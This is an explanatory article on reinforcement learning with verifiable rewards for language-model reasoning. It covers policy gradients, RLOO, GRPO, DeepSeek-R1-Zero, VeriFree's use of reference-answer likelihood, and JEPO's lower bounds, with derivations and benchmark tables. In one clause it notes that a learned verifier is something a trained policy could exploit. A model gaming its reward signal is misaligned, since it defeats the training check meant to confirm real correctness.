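# Reference Answers in Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Reasoning: On-Policy Exploration and External Supervision

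## Learning to reason from questions with known answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and the training procedure makes replies with correct answers more likely and those with wrong answers less likely. The training data need not contain any reasoning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that the team behind the name first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground-truth rewards. The broader name also covers tasks without a single right answer, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. When a correct answer is known, training can use it in more than one way, and the choice affects what the model learns.

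### Questions, reasoning traces and reference answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the question and the text so far, and the sampling program draws one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over its possible replies to a question $x$. It is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights.

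*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's reply into a reasoning trace $z$, which is everything the model writes before its final answer, and the answer $y$. The reference answer $y^*$ is the answer marked correct in the training data. Reference answers are often very short. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they average one word in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and 1.3 words in MATH, a harder collection. A reference solution is much longer because it is a complete worked solution, including the reasoning, from a person or another model.

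A verifier decides whether $y$ counts as equivalent to $y^*$, and the binary reward is 1 if it does and 0 if not. A good verifier accepts an equivalent answer even if it is written differently, such as 1.6 when the reference answer is 8/5. For mathematics, the verifier is usually a short program that finds the final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with the reference by rule. In the exam questions that Su and colleagues analysed, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, and the share fell to 45.4% for questions from many subjects. A second language model can compare the remaining answers with their references.

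### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to teach a model from examples is supervised fine-tuning. Somebody supplies a text, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that text, token by token. If the supplied text consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}).$$

A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, while a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so unlikely tokens dominate. Lambert notes that this is the same loss as in pretraining, the first phase of training, which uses large amounts of general text. The main difference is that trainers leave the question's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write replies rather than questions.

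A model trained to reproduce reference solutions learns somebody's reasoning, whereas one trained to reproduce bare reference answers learns to state a result without reasoning. Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on bare answers, and its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 43.4% to 45.7%. Reinforcement learning with a rule-based binary reward raised the same model's accuracy to 57.2%. The two methods performed almost equally on college exam questions from many subjects, where rules can check fewer of the answers. Accuracy there rose from 15.0% to 23.1% with training on bare answers and to 24.2% with reinforcement learning.

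### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning replaces the supplied text with text that the model has sampled. Write $o = (z, y)$ for a sampled reply and $R(o)$ for its reward. The goal is to maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(o)] = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\, R(o).$$

The reward of a given reply does not change with the weights. Only the probabilities do, so the gradient is $\sum_o R(o)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$. Nobody can compute a sum over all possible texts, but the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ turns it into an average over samples:

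$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient, and the basic algorithm built on it is called REINFORCE. The trainer samples some replies, scores each one, and multiplies the score by the gradient of that reply's log-probability. The verifier can be any program, because the calculation doesn't require its derivative.

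The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$ is also the direction that supervised fine-tuning would follow with $o$ as the target text. With a binary reward, the plain policy gradient therefore amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct replies, because wrong replies get a weight of zero.

Estimates from a handful of samples are noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. The difference $R(o) - b$ is the advantage. Subtracting $b$ leaves the expected gradient as it was, provided that $b$ does not depend on the reply it applies to:

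$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big] = b \sum_o \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so a constant push on every reply cancels out.

A toy policy with two possible answers, right and wrong, and one adjustable number (the log-odds of a right answer) illustrates the effect on the noise. If the policy is right a quarter of the time, the expected gradient is 0.1875 with or without a baseline, but subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 cuts the variance of a single-sample estimate from 0.105 to 0.047. At a success rate of 90%, however, subtracting the mean reward makes the estimate noisier.

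### Comparing several replies to one question

A natural baseline is the model's average reward on the question at hand, and the cheapest way to estimate it is to sample several replies to that question. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought one such method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), to the training of language models. They treated the whole reply as a single action and gave each of $K$ replies the mean reward of the other $K-1$ as its baseline:

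$$A_i = R(o_i) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R(o_j).$$

The baseline for each reply does not use that reply's reward, so the proof above still holds and the estimate stays unbiased. Ahmadian and colleagues were tuning models to human preferences in dialogue and summaries, not for reasoning, but the formula is the same for any source of reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each reply with the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

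$$A_i = \frac{R(o_i) - \operatorname{mean}(R(o_1), \dots, R(o_G))}{\operatorname{std}(R(o_1), \dots, R(o_G))}.$$

Suppose the reference answer is 8/5 and four sampled replies end in 1.6, 5/8, 3 and 2. The verifier accepts the first and rejects the rest. Under RLOO, the correct reply has a baseline of 0 because the other three are wrong, and each wrong reply has a baseline of 1/3. Under GRPO, the group mean is 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation of a group of $N$ binary rewards with $k$ successes as $\sqrt{(k/N)(1-k/N)}$, which is 0.433 here.

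| Reply | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct reply | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Each of the three wrong replies | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

Both methods push the correct reply up three times as hard as they push each wrong one down. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. A slip in the correct reply's reasoning therefore becomes more likely along with everything else in it, and a sound step in a failed reply becomes less likely. Only over many samples do the steps that really lead to right answers pull ahead. (If all four replies fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing.)

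In this example GRPO's advantages are 1.73 times RLOO's. This factor matters because it varies with how many replies succeed. With one success in sixteen, the correct reply gets an advantage of 1 under RLOO and 3.87 under GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias, since it gives questions of different difficulty different weights, and proposes dropping the standard deviation, which leaves RLOO up to a fixed factor. The same paper also criticizes GRPO for dividing each reply's contribution by its length, which reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong reply and may be one reason why replies grow longer during training.

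There is still a case for dividing by the standard deviation. Lambert points out that a question with one success among many failures may be the kind of hard case the model can learn most from, and that removing the division gives it less weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that, for large groups and ignoring clipping, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the question. That curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so a small gain on a very hard or very easy question counts for more than an equal gain on one that the model solves half the time.

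### On-policy and off-policy training

The policy gradient derivation assumes that samples come from the current model. Training on such samples is on-policy. Off-policy training uses text from another source, such as a person, a stronger model or an older version of the same model. Supervised fine-tuning on a reference solution is therefore off-policy. Most reinforcement learning of language models is slightly off-policy, because sampling is slow and trainers often take several gradient steps on each batch of replies. After the first step, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the replies. Lambert gives one to four steps per batch as common practice.

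GRPO corrects for the gap by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the text's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. Clipping, which comes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it has left a narrow band around 1. This is meant to keep any single batch from moving the model too far. A separate penalty, proportional to a measure of distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Neither clipping nor the penalty is essential. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in their runs, and according to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty to allow more exploration.

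### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the spread of the recipe

Researchers had rewarded models for correct answers since at least 2022. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 what the approach could do at scale, but OpenAI did not publish its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward gave equal weight to a rule-based check of the final answer and to whether the reasoning was between the right tags, but did not assess the reasoning itself. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 sampled replies per question. Each round of sampling produced enough replies for 16 steps, so by the last of these steps the model had been updated 15 times since generating them.

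R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek said it left out human examples because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. The result is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't test it, which would require a comparison with the same model trained on examples first. R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was hard to read. For the companion model, DeepSeek-R1, the company returned to supplied text, starting with thousands of examples of readable reasoning.

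R1 quickly influenced other work. Sun, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, thought that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might owe something to it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, call reinforcement learning "a dominant framework" for the training that follows pretraining. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book calls it a "load-bearing component" of the most advanced models. In several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train a set of specialist models with reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model. Published comparisons of the variants are smaller in scale, and many use open models of roughly 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in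 *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, compared GRPO with several of its variants on somewhat larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### Three uses of a reference answer

R1-Zero's training used the reference answer only to grade the model's own answers. The verifier checked each answer against the reference and returned a reward of 1 or 0, and the model never saw the reference itself. This kind of verifier accepts equivalent forms of an answer, so a reply that ends in 1.6 earns full reward when the reference is 8/5.

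A reference answer can also be used as a training target. The trainer appends it to a reasoning trace sampled from the model and trains the model to make the answer more likely after that trace, much as in supervised fine-tuning. The probability the model assigns to the answer can also serve as a reward for the trace. This requires no verifier, so it can be used in subjects where answers are hard to check. But the wording of the reference answer matters, because training on "8/5" does not directly make the equivalent answer "1.6" more likely.

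Finally, the answer can guide the search for reasoning. A model that keeps failing on a question may find reasoning that leads to the answer if the prompt includes that answer, or part of a worked solution, as a hint. The model still writes the reasoning, but the text is no longer strictly on-policy because the model will not have such a hint when it answers new questions.

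## The two parts of the gradient: rewarding the reasoning and teaching the answer

If only one string counts as correct, grading the model's own answers with an ordinary binary reward produces a gradient that includes a part training the model to write the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues isolate this part and build a training method on it, which they call VeriFree because it needs no verifier.

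### From sampled answers to a probability

The model samples a reasoning trace $z$ and then an answer $y$. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the probability of the trace, $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, multiplied by the probability of the answer after that trace, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$.

Suppose that $y^*$ is the only correct string. The reward is then $\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}$, which equals 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than a real verifier, which would also accept equivalent answers. The expected reward is

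$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\big].$$

Now hold the trace fixed and work out the inner average. It is a sum over every answer the model might write, and all of them except $y^*$ contribute zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\, \mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = p(z).$$

Here $p(z)$ is shorthand for the probability that the model writes the reference answer after the trace $z$. The expected reward becomes

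$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[p(z)] = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, p(z).$$

Under exact matching, the expected binary reward equals the marginal likelihood of the reference answer, which is the probability that the model gives that answer to the question, averaged over all the reasoning traces it might write. Maximising the expected reward therefore also maximises the marginal likelihood.

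The sum over traces is still far too large to compute, so the trainer has to sample traces, but it doesn't need to sample answers. It appends $y^*$ to a sampled trace, runs the model once over the combined text, and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This takes less compute than generating an answer, which requires a separate step for each token.

### Two terms from the product rule

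The model's weights affect $J$ in two ways. They determine which traces the model writes, and they determine how likely the reference answer is after each trace. The product rule separates the two effects:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_z \Big[\, p(z)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta p(z) \Big].$$

The identity that produced the policy gradient, $\nabla f = f\, \nabla \log f$, applies to both parts and turns the sum into an average over sampled traces:

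$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\, p(z) \big( \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)}_{\text{reasoning term}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)}_{\text{reference-answer term}} \big) \Big].$$

The reasoning term is a policy gradient in which $p(z)$ replaces the verifier's score, so a trace gets a high reward if the model would probably go on to write the reference answer. The reference-answer term is the supervised fine-tuning gradient for $y^*$ given the question and the trace, also weighted by $p(z)$.

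The usual derivation of the policy gradient has no such extra term, because a verifier's score for a given reply stays the same when the weights change. The reward $p(z)$ does change, since the model itself supplies it. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, give the general rule. For any reward $R_\theta(z)$ that depends on the model, the gradient of the expected reward is

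$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[R_\theta(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta(z)\big].$$

Setting $R_\theta(z) = p(z)$ gives the result above, while a reward of $\log p(z)$ gives different weights.

### Whether the reference-answer term is outside supervision

With a weight of $p(z)$, the reference-answer term adds nothing on average to what a binary reward already does. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriFree as a likelihood reward with "an auxiliary finetuning loss", which suggests that the term is an addition to reinforcement learning. This is a fair description of the mechanics, because the target text comes from the dataset and the model may never have sampled it.

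The gradient for sampled answers shows why:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_z\, \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\} \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big)\Big].$$

After a given trace, the model writes $y^*$ with probability $p(z)$. With a binary reward, the update raises the log-probability of $y^*$ at full strength when the model writes $y^*$, and is zero otherwise. The average update is $p(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$, which equals the weighted reference-answer term. If $p(z)$ is 0.1, the binary reward gives a full-strength update in one of every ten samples on average, while VeriFree gives an update of one-tenth strength in every sample.

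GRPO corrects for off-policy text using the ratio of its current probability to its original probability, which leads to the same weight. If a dataset always supplies $y^*$, the original probability is 1 and the ratio is $p(z)$. VeriFree therefore recovers the on-policy gradient even though it trains on an off-policy answer.

Any other weight breaks the equality. Some related methods use a constant weight of 1, which trains the model on the reference answer just as strongly when the trace points to a different answer. A binary reward would not do that, so in these methods the reference answer does act as outside supervision.

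Even with the right weight, the two methods agree only on average. If $p(z)$ is 0.01, a trainer using binary rewards samples the reference answer about once in 100 attempts, so most small groups don't contain it. VeriFree moves the model towards that answer in every group, but only slightly, because the weight shrinks along with the probability. An answer with almost zero probability therefore has almost no influence, unlike in supervised fine-tuning.

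### An example with four traces

Suppose the model samples four traces for one question, and the reference answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 after them. VeriFree subtracts a leave-one-out baseline from the reward in the reasoning term, as RLOO does, and leaves the weight of the reference-answer term alone. For a group of $G$ traces, the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big[ A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x) + p(z_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_i) \Big], \qquad A_i = p(z_i) - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} p(z_j).$$

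The trace at 0.9 has an advantage of about 0.70, which is 0.9 minus the other three traces' mean of 0.203. The same calculation gives the advantages of the other three.

| $p(z)$ | Advantage (reasoning term) | Weight (reference-answer term) | $p(z)(1-p(z))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.37 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The update makes the traces at 0.9 and 0.5 more likely and the other two less likely, and it makes the reference answer more likely after all four. For the trace at 0.1, the model learns to reason that way less often, but to give the right answer slightly more often when it does. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) uses the same pair of weights to explain how a reference answer can shape a reasoning trace that no external verifier has evaluated.

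The size of the push depends on the derivative of $\log p$ as well as the weight. If a single adjustable number, the log-odds of the reference answer, controlled the outcome after each trace, that derivative would be $1 - p$ and the push would be $p(1-p)$, shown in the last column. The reference-answer term would then have the most effect on the trace with $p = 0.5$, where the model is undecided, and equal effects on the traces with $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$.

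A binary reward gives the same four traces much noisier advantages. Suppose the model samples one answer after each trace. In about 40% of cases, only the trace at 0.9 leads to the reference answer, and the trace at 0.5 gets an advantage of −0.33, the same as the trace at 0.01. In another 40% of cases, only the traces at 0.9 and 0.5 succeed, and the trace at 0.5 gets +0.67. Its average advantage over all possible outcomes is 0.16, the value VeriFree assigns directly. In 4.5% of cases, all four answers are wrong, so every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the gradient.

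### Why averaging over answers reduces the noise

Zhou and colleagues prove in general that VeriFree's single-sample gradient estimate never has higher variance than the binary-reward estimate. To see why, let $v(z) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$ be the full update after a correct answer. For a given trace $z$, the binary estimate equals $v(z)$ with probability $p(z)$ and zero otherwise, so its average is $p(z)\, v(z)$, which is the VeriFree estimate.

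The law of total variance splits the noise in the binary estimate into the part that comes from the choice of trace and the part that comes from the choice of answer. Adding up the variances of all the gradient's components gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{binary}) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{VeriFree}) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(z)(1 - p(z))\, \lVert v(z) \rVert^2\big].$$

The last term cannot be negative, which proves the theorem. Statisticians call the technique Rao–Blackwellization. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines it for policy gradients as replacing an unbiased estimate with its conditional expectation, which substitutes an exact average for some of the random sampling. The same work describes its explicit use in language model training as just beginning.

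The four traces give an idea of the size of the effect. If each is equally likely to come up, the binary reward has a variance of 0.235. Differences between the traces account for 0.125 of this, and the random draw of the answer accounts for the other 0.110. Exact averaging removes the second part, nearly half of the total. (These figures are for the reward. The saving in the gradient also depends on the length of $v(z)$ for each trace.)

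The noise reduction is largest when the answer is still uncertain after the reasoning, and it disappears when $p(z)$ is 0 or 1. A trace that already contains a conclusion usually leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so there is little noise to remove. The noise from sampling the trace remains, and a trace may have hundreds of tokens while the answer has only a few.

Zhou and colleagues' theorem compares estimates without baselines. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for a group of samples with leave-one-out baselines, which is closer to how people train these models. Both results assume that only one answer string is correct. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when several are correct, sampling answers can be less noisy in the worst case.

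### Why only the reasoning term has a baseline

With a binary reward, the trainer multiplies the gradient of the entire reply, including the answer, by the advantage. VeriFree applies its baseline only to the reasoning. This difference follows from the same averaging over answers.

The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged holds only for text sampled from the model. With a binary reward, the answer is such a text. If $b$ is the baseline, the average update to the answer after a given trace is

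$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[(\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\} - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] = p(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) - b \cdot 0.$$

The baseline drops out of the answer term when the trainer averages over answers, and Tang and colleagues show that this also happens with leave-one-out baselines. The baseline remains in the reasoning term because the trainer still samples the traces.

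Subtracting $b$ from the weight of the reference-answer term would be a mistake, because that term always contains the same string, $y^*$, and so no average over sampled answers cancels the subtraction. In the example, the weights would become 0.70, 0.16, −0.37 and −0.49, and the update would make the correct answer less likely after the two weakest traces.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the baseline from the reasoning term in a run with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, final accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, was more than 3% lower. The baseline does not change the expected gradient, so the likely cause is noisier training. Without the baseline, every trace in the example has a positive weight, even the one at 0.01. Weak traces then become less likely only because better ones are reinforced more strongly, and that difference takes many samples to show.

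### Where the trace ends and the answer begins

Replacing the model's own answer with the reference answer is harder than editing text, because a language model works with tokens, and the same characters can form different tokens depending on what comes next.

VeriFree prompts the model to put its final answer between two tags, the first of which is the word "answer" in angle brackets. Cutting the text just after this tag to replace the sampled answer with the reference answer can cause a tokenization problem, because the tag's closing bracket may merge with the first characters of the answer into a single token. If the reference answer starts differently from the sampled one, the bracket may end up in a different token after the swap. The trainer would then compute probabilities for a token sequence that the model did not produce and might rarely produce, which would bring off-policy text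 into a method whose derivation assumes on-policy traces.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by ending the trace one character earlier, after the letter "r" and before the closing bracket. Standard token vocabularies have no token that contains those two characters side by side, so a token always ends there. A dedicated marker token would also have fixed the boundary, but they were concerned that adding a token the pretrained model had never seen could harm performance. The earlier cut also lets the sampling program stop as soon as the model reaches that point, without generating an answer that the trainer would discard.

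In a test on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, cutting the text after the full tag made training unstable and lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use the same earlier cut for their likelihood rewards and confirm that it works with both the Llama and Qwen vocabularies.

### VeriFree against a verifier model

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning first. Their training questions came from WebInstruct, a collection of web questions on many subjects. They kept questions with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens and used a 72-billion-parameter model to filter out poor-quality items, which left about 61,000. Each step used 16 questions with eight sampled traces per question, and they used each batch for only one update, so the training stayed on-policy. The two smaller models trained for about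 4,000 steps and the largest for about 3,000.

For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model. Its developers had fine-tuned it on judgments from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about whether two answers were equivalent. The table shows accuracy in per cent on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions in 14 subject categories, and on two sets of graduate-level questions, SuperGPQA (about 26,000 questions) and the much smaller GPQA-Diamond.

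| Model and test | Before training | Verifier model | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7B, SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B, SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| 1.7B, GPQA-Diamond | 17.7 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| 4B, GPQA-Diamond | 24.7 | 44.4 | 42.4 |
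| 8B, GPQA-Diamond | 38.9 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

Both methods improved the models a great deal, and the differences between the methods are small by comparison. On MMLU-Pro, the limited number of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.4 points, and variation between training runs would add to that. The 1.3-point gap between the methods on the 8-billion-parameter model may be real, but the results for the smaller models are effectively ties. GPQA-Diamond has too few questions to show which method is better. Zhou and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter models on it with six combinations of sampling settings and length limits, and each method scored higher in three of them.

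The mathematics results are more mixed. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when trained with VeriFree, and 76.2% when trained with the verifier model. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, it scored 30.5% with VeriFree and 39.0% with the verifier, compared with 38.2% before any training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored lower with VeriFree than with the verifier on both tests.

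VeriFree also reached a given MMLU-Pro accuracy in fewer steps in the 8-billion-parameter run, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its lower variance. That is plausible, but the two methods were also maximising different rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The verifier model accepts equivalent answers and can make mistakes, while VeriFree scores a single string. For one training question, the reference answer is "cepheid variable stars" and the trained model writes "Cepheid variables". The comparison runs also subtracted 0.5 from the reward for a badly formatted reply and up to another 0.5 for an answer whose length differed from the reference answer's.

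A smaller experiment comes closer to the conditions of the theorem. Zhou and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on about 12,000 mathematics problems, once with a rule-based verifier and once with VeriFree. The model trained with the verifier scored 83.8% on MATH-500 and 92.7% on GSM8K, while the one trained with VeriFree scored 84.6% and 92.6%. Both scored 42.65% on Minerva. VeriFree had its largest lead on the 2024 AIME, at 21.5% against 18.5%, but that competition has only 30 problems.

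VeriFree's main practical advantage is that it achieves similar accuracy without a second model. There is no verifier to train or keep in memory, and none for the policy to exploit. Zhou and colleagues trained on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs. But the method needs a reference answer for every question, so it can't be used for programming tasks that come only with tests.

### Results from other groups

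Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree's published code on Qwen2.5-7B while developing a competing method. VeriFree raised accuracy on a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions from 45.3% to 53.8%. Training with a rule-based verifier reached 55.1%, and General Reasoner, which relies on a verifier model, reached 55.4%. The differences between the three methods could be due to chance in a sample of this size. But VeriFree also averaged lower across seven tests, scoring 49.4%, against 52.6% for the rule-based verifier and 52.0% for General Reasoner. These results are less favourable to VeriFree than Zhou and colleagues' own comparison, although the methods were not all trained on the same questions.

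Kwiatkowski and colleagues provide a more direct test, because their binary reward also required an exact match with the reference answer. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on two sets of math problems, MATH and DeepScaleR, and averaged the results over two runs. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model always picks its most probable next token.

| Model and data | Binary, 32 traces | Probability, 32 traces | Binary, 4 traces | Probability, 4 traces |
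|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 31.8 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 | 37.6 |

With 32 traces per question, the probability reward was ahead in all four cases, mostly by small margins, but with four traces it was ahead in only two. If lower variance were the main reason for the lead, the benefit should be clearer with four traces, where each update is noisier.

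The objective $J$ instead measures how often the model is right when it samples its answers at random. On that measure, with 32 traces per question, the two rewards gave the Llama model nearly identical results on both collections. The Qwen model scored about two points higher with the binary reward, at 55.4% against 53.3% on MATH and 38.6% against 36.8% on DeepScaleR.

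## Maximising the probability or the log-probability of the reference answer

VeriFree's reward is the probability of the reference answer. Supervised fine-tuning and pretraining maximise a log-probability instead, and several methods do the same when training with reasoning traces. For a single question, the probability and its logarithm increase together, but using the logarithm still changes training because it affects which traces and questions contribute most to the gradient.

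### The trace as a hidden variable

In a dataset of questions and reference answers, the reasoning is a hidden, or latent, variable, meaning that it helped produce the data but nobody recorded it. The marginal likelihood $P = \mathbb{E}_z[p(z)]$ averages $p(z)$ over reasoning traces $z$, where $p(z)$ is again the probability of the reference answer after the trace $z$.

The standard way to fit a model with hidden variables is to maximise the sum of $\log P$ over the questions. If the model answers each question once in an exam with one mark per question, the sum of $P$ is its expected mark, and the sum of $\log P$ is the logarithm of its chance of full marks. A single question with $P$ near zero lowers the expected mark by at most one, but it brings the chance of full marks close to zero.

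The gradient of $\log P$ is $\nabla_\theta P / P$, which is hard to estimate because the numerator and denominator are both averages over all possible traces. With a single sampled trace, the estimate of the numerator contains the factor $p(z)$ and the estimate of the denominator is $p(z)$, so the two cancel and the update would reinforce good and bad traces equally.

### JEPO's lower bound

Tang and colleagues get around this problem with a method called Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization (JEPO). It relies on Jensen's inequality, which states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

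$$\log P = \log \mathbb{E}_z[p(z)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_z[\log p(z)].$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary average over traces, so a trainer can estimate its gradient from samples. The general rule for rewards that depend on the model gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big].$$

The reasoning term now has $\log p(z)$ as its reward. The reference-answer term has a constant weight of 1, whereas in VeriFree its weight is $p(z)$. Without a reasoning trace, only the reference-answer term would remain, and the method would be supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers alone.

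The four traces from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, show how loose the bound can be. If they are equally likely, $P$ is 0.378 and its logarithm is −0.97. The average of the four logarithms is −1.93, which corresponds to a probability of 0.146. The bound is exact only if every trace gives the reference answer the same probability. Raising it therefore makes the answer more likely overall and also makes its probability vary less between traces.

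### A tighter bound from several traces

The gap shrinks if the trainer averages the probabilities of several traces before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, \dots, z_n}\Big[\log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i)\Big].$$

With $n = 1$ this is the simple bound. It never gets looser as $n$ grows, and under mild conditions it approaches $\log P$. Tang and colleagues prefer this to the standard remedy of training a second model that sees the answer and proposes suitable traces, because training another large model is expensive.

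The whole group now shares one reward. To work out the contribution of trace $i$, the trainer subtracts the value that the other traces would have achieved without it:

$$A_i = \log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j} p(z_j) - \log \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} p(z_j).$$

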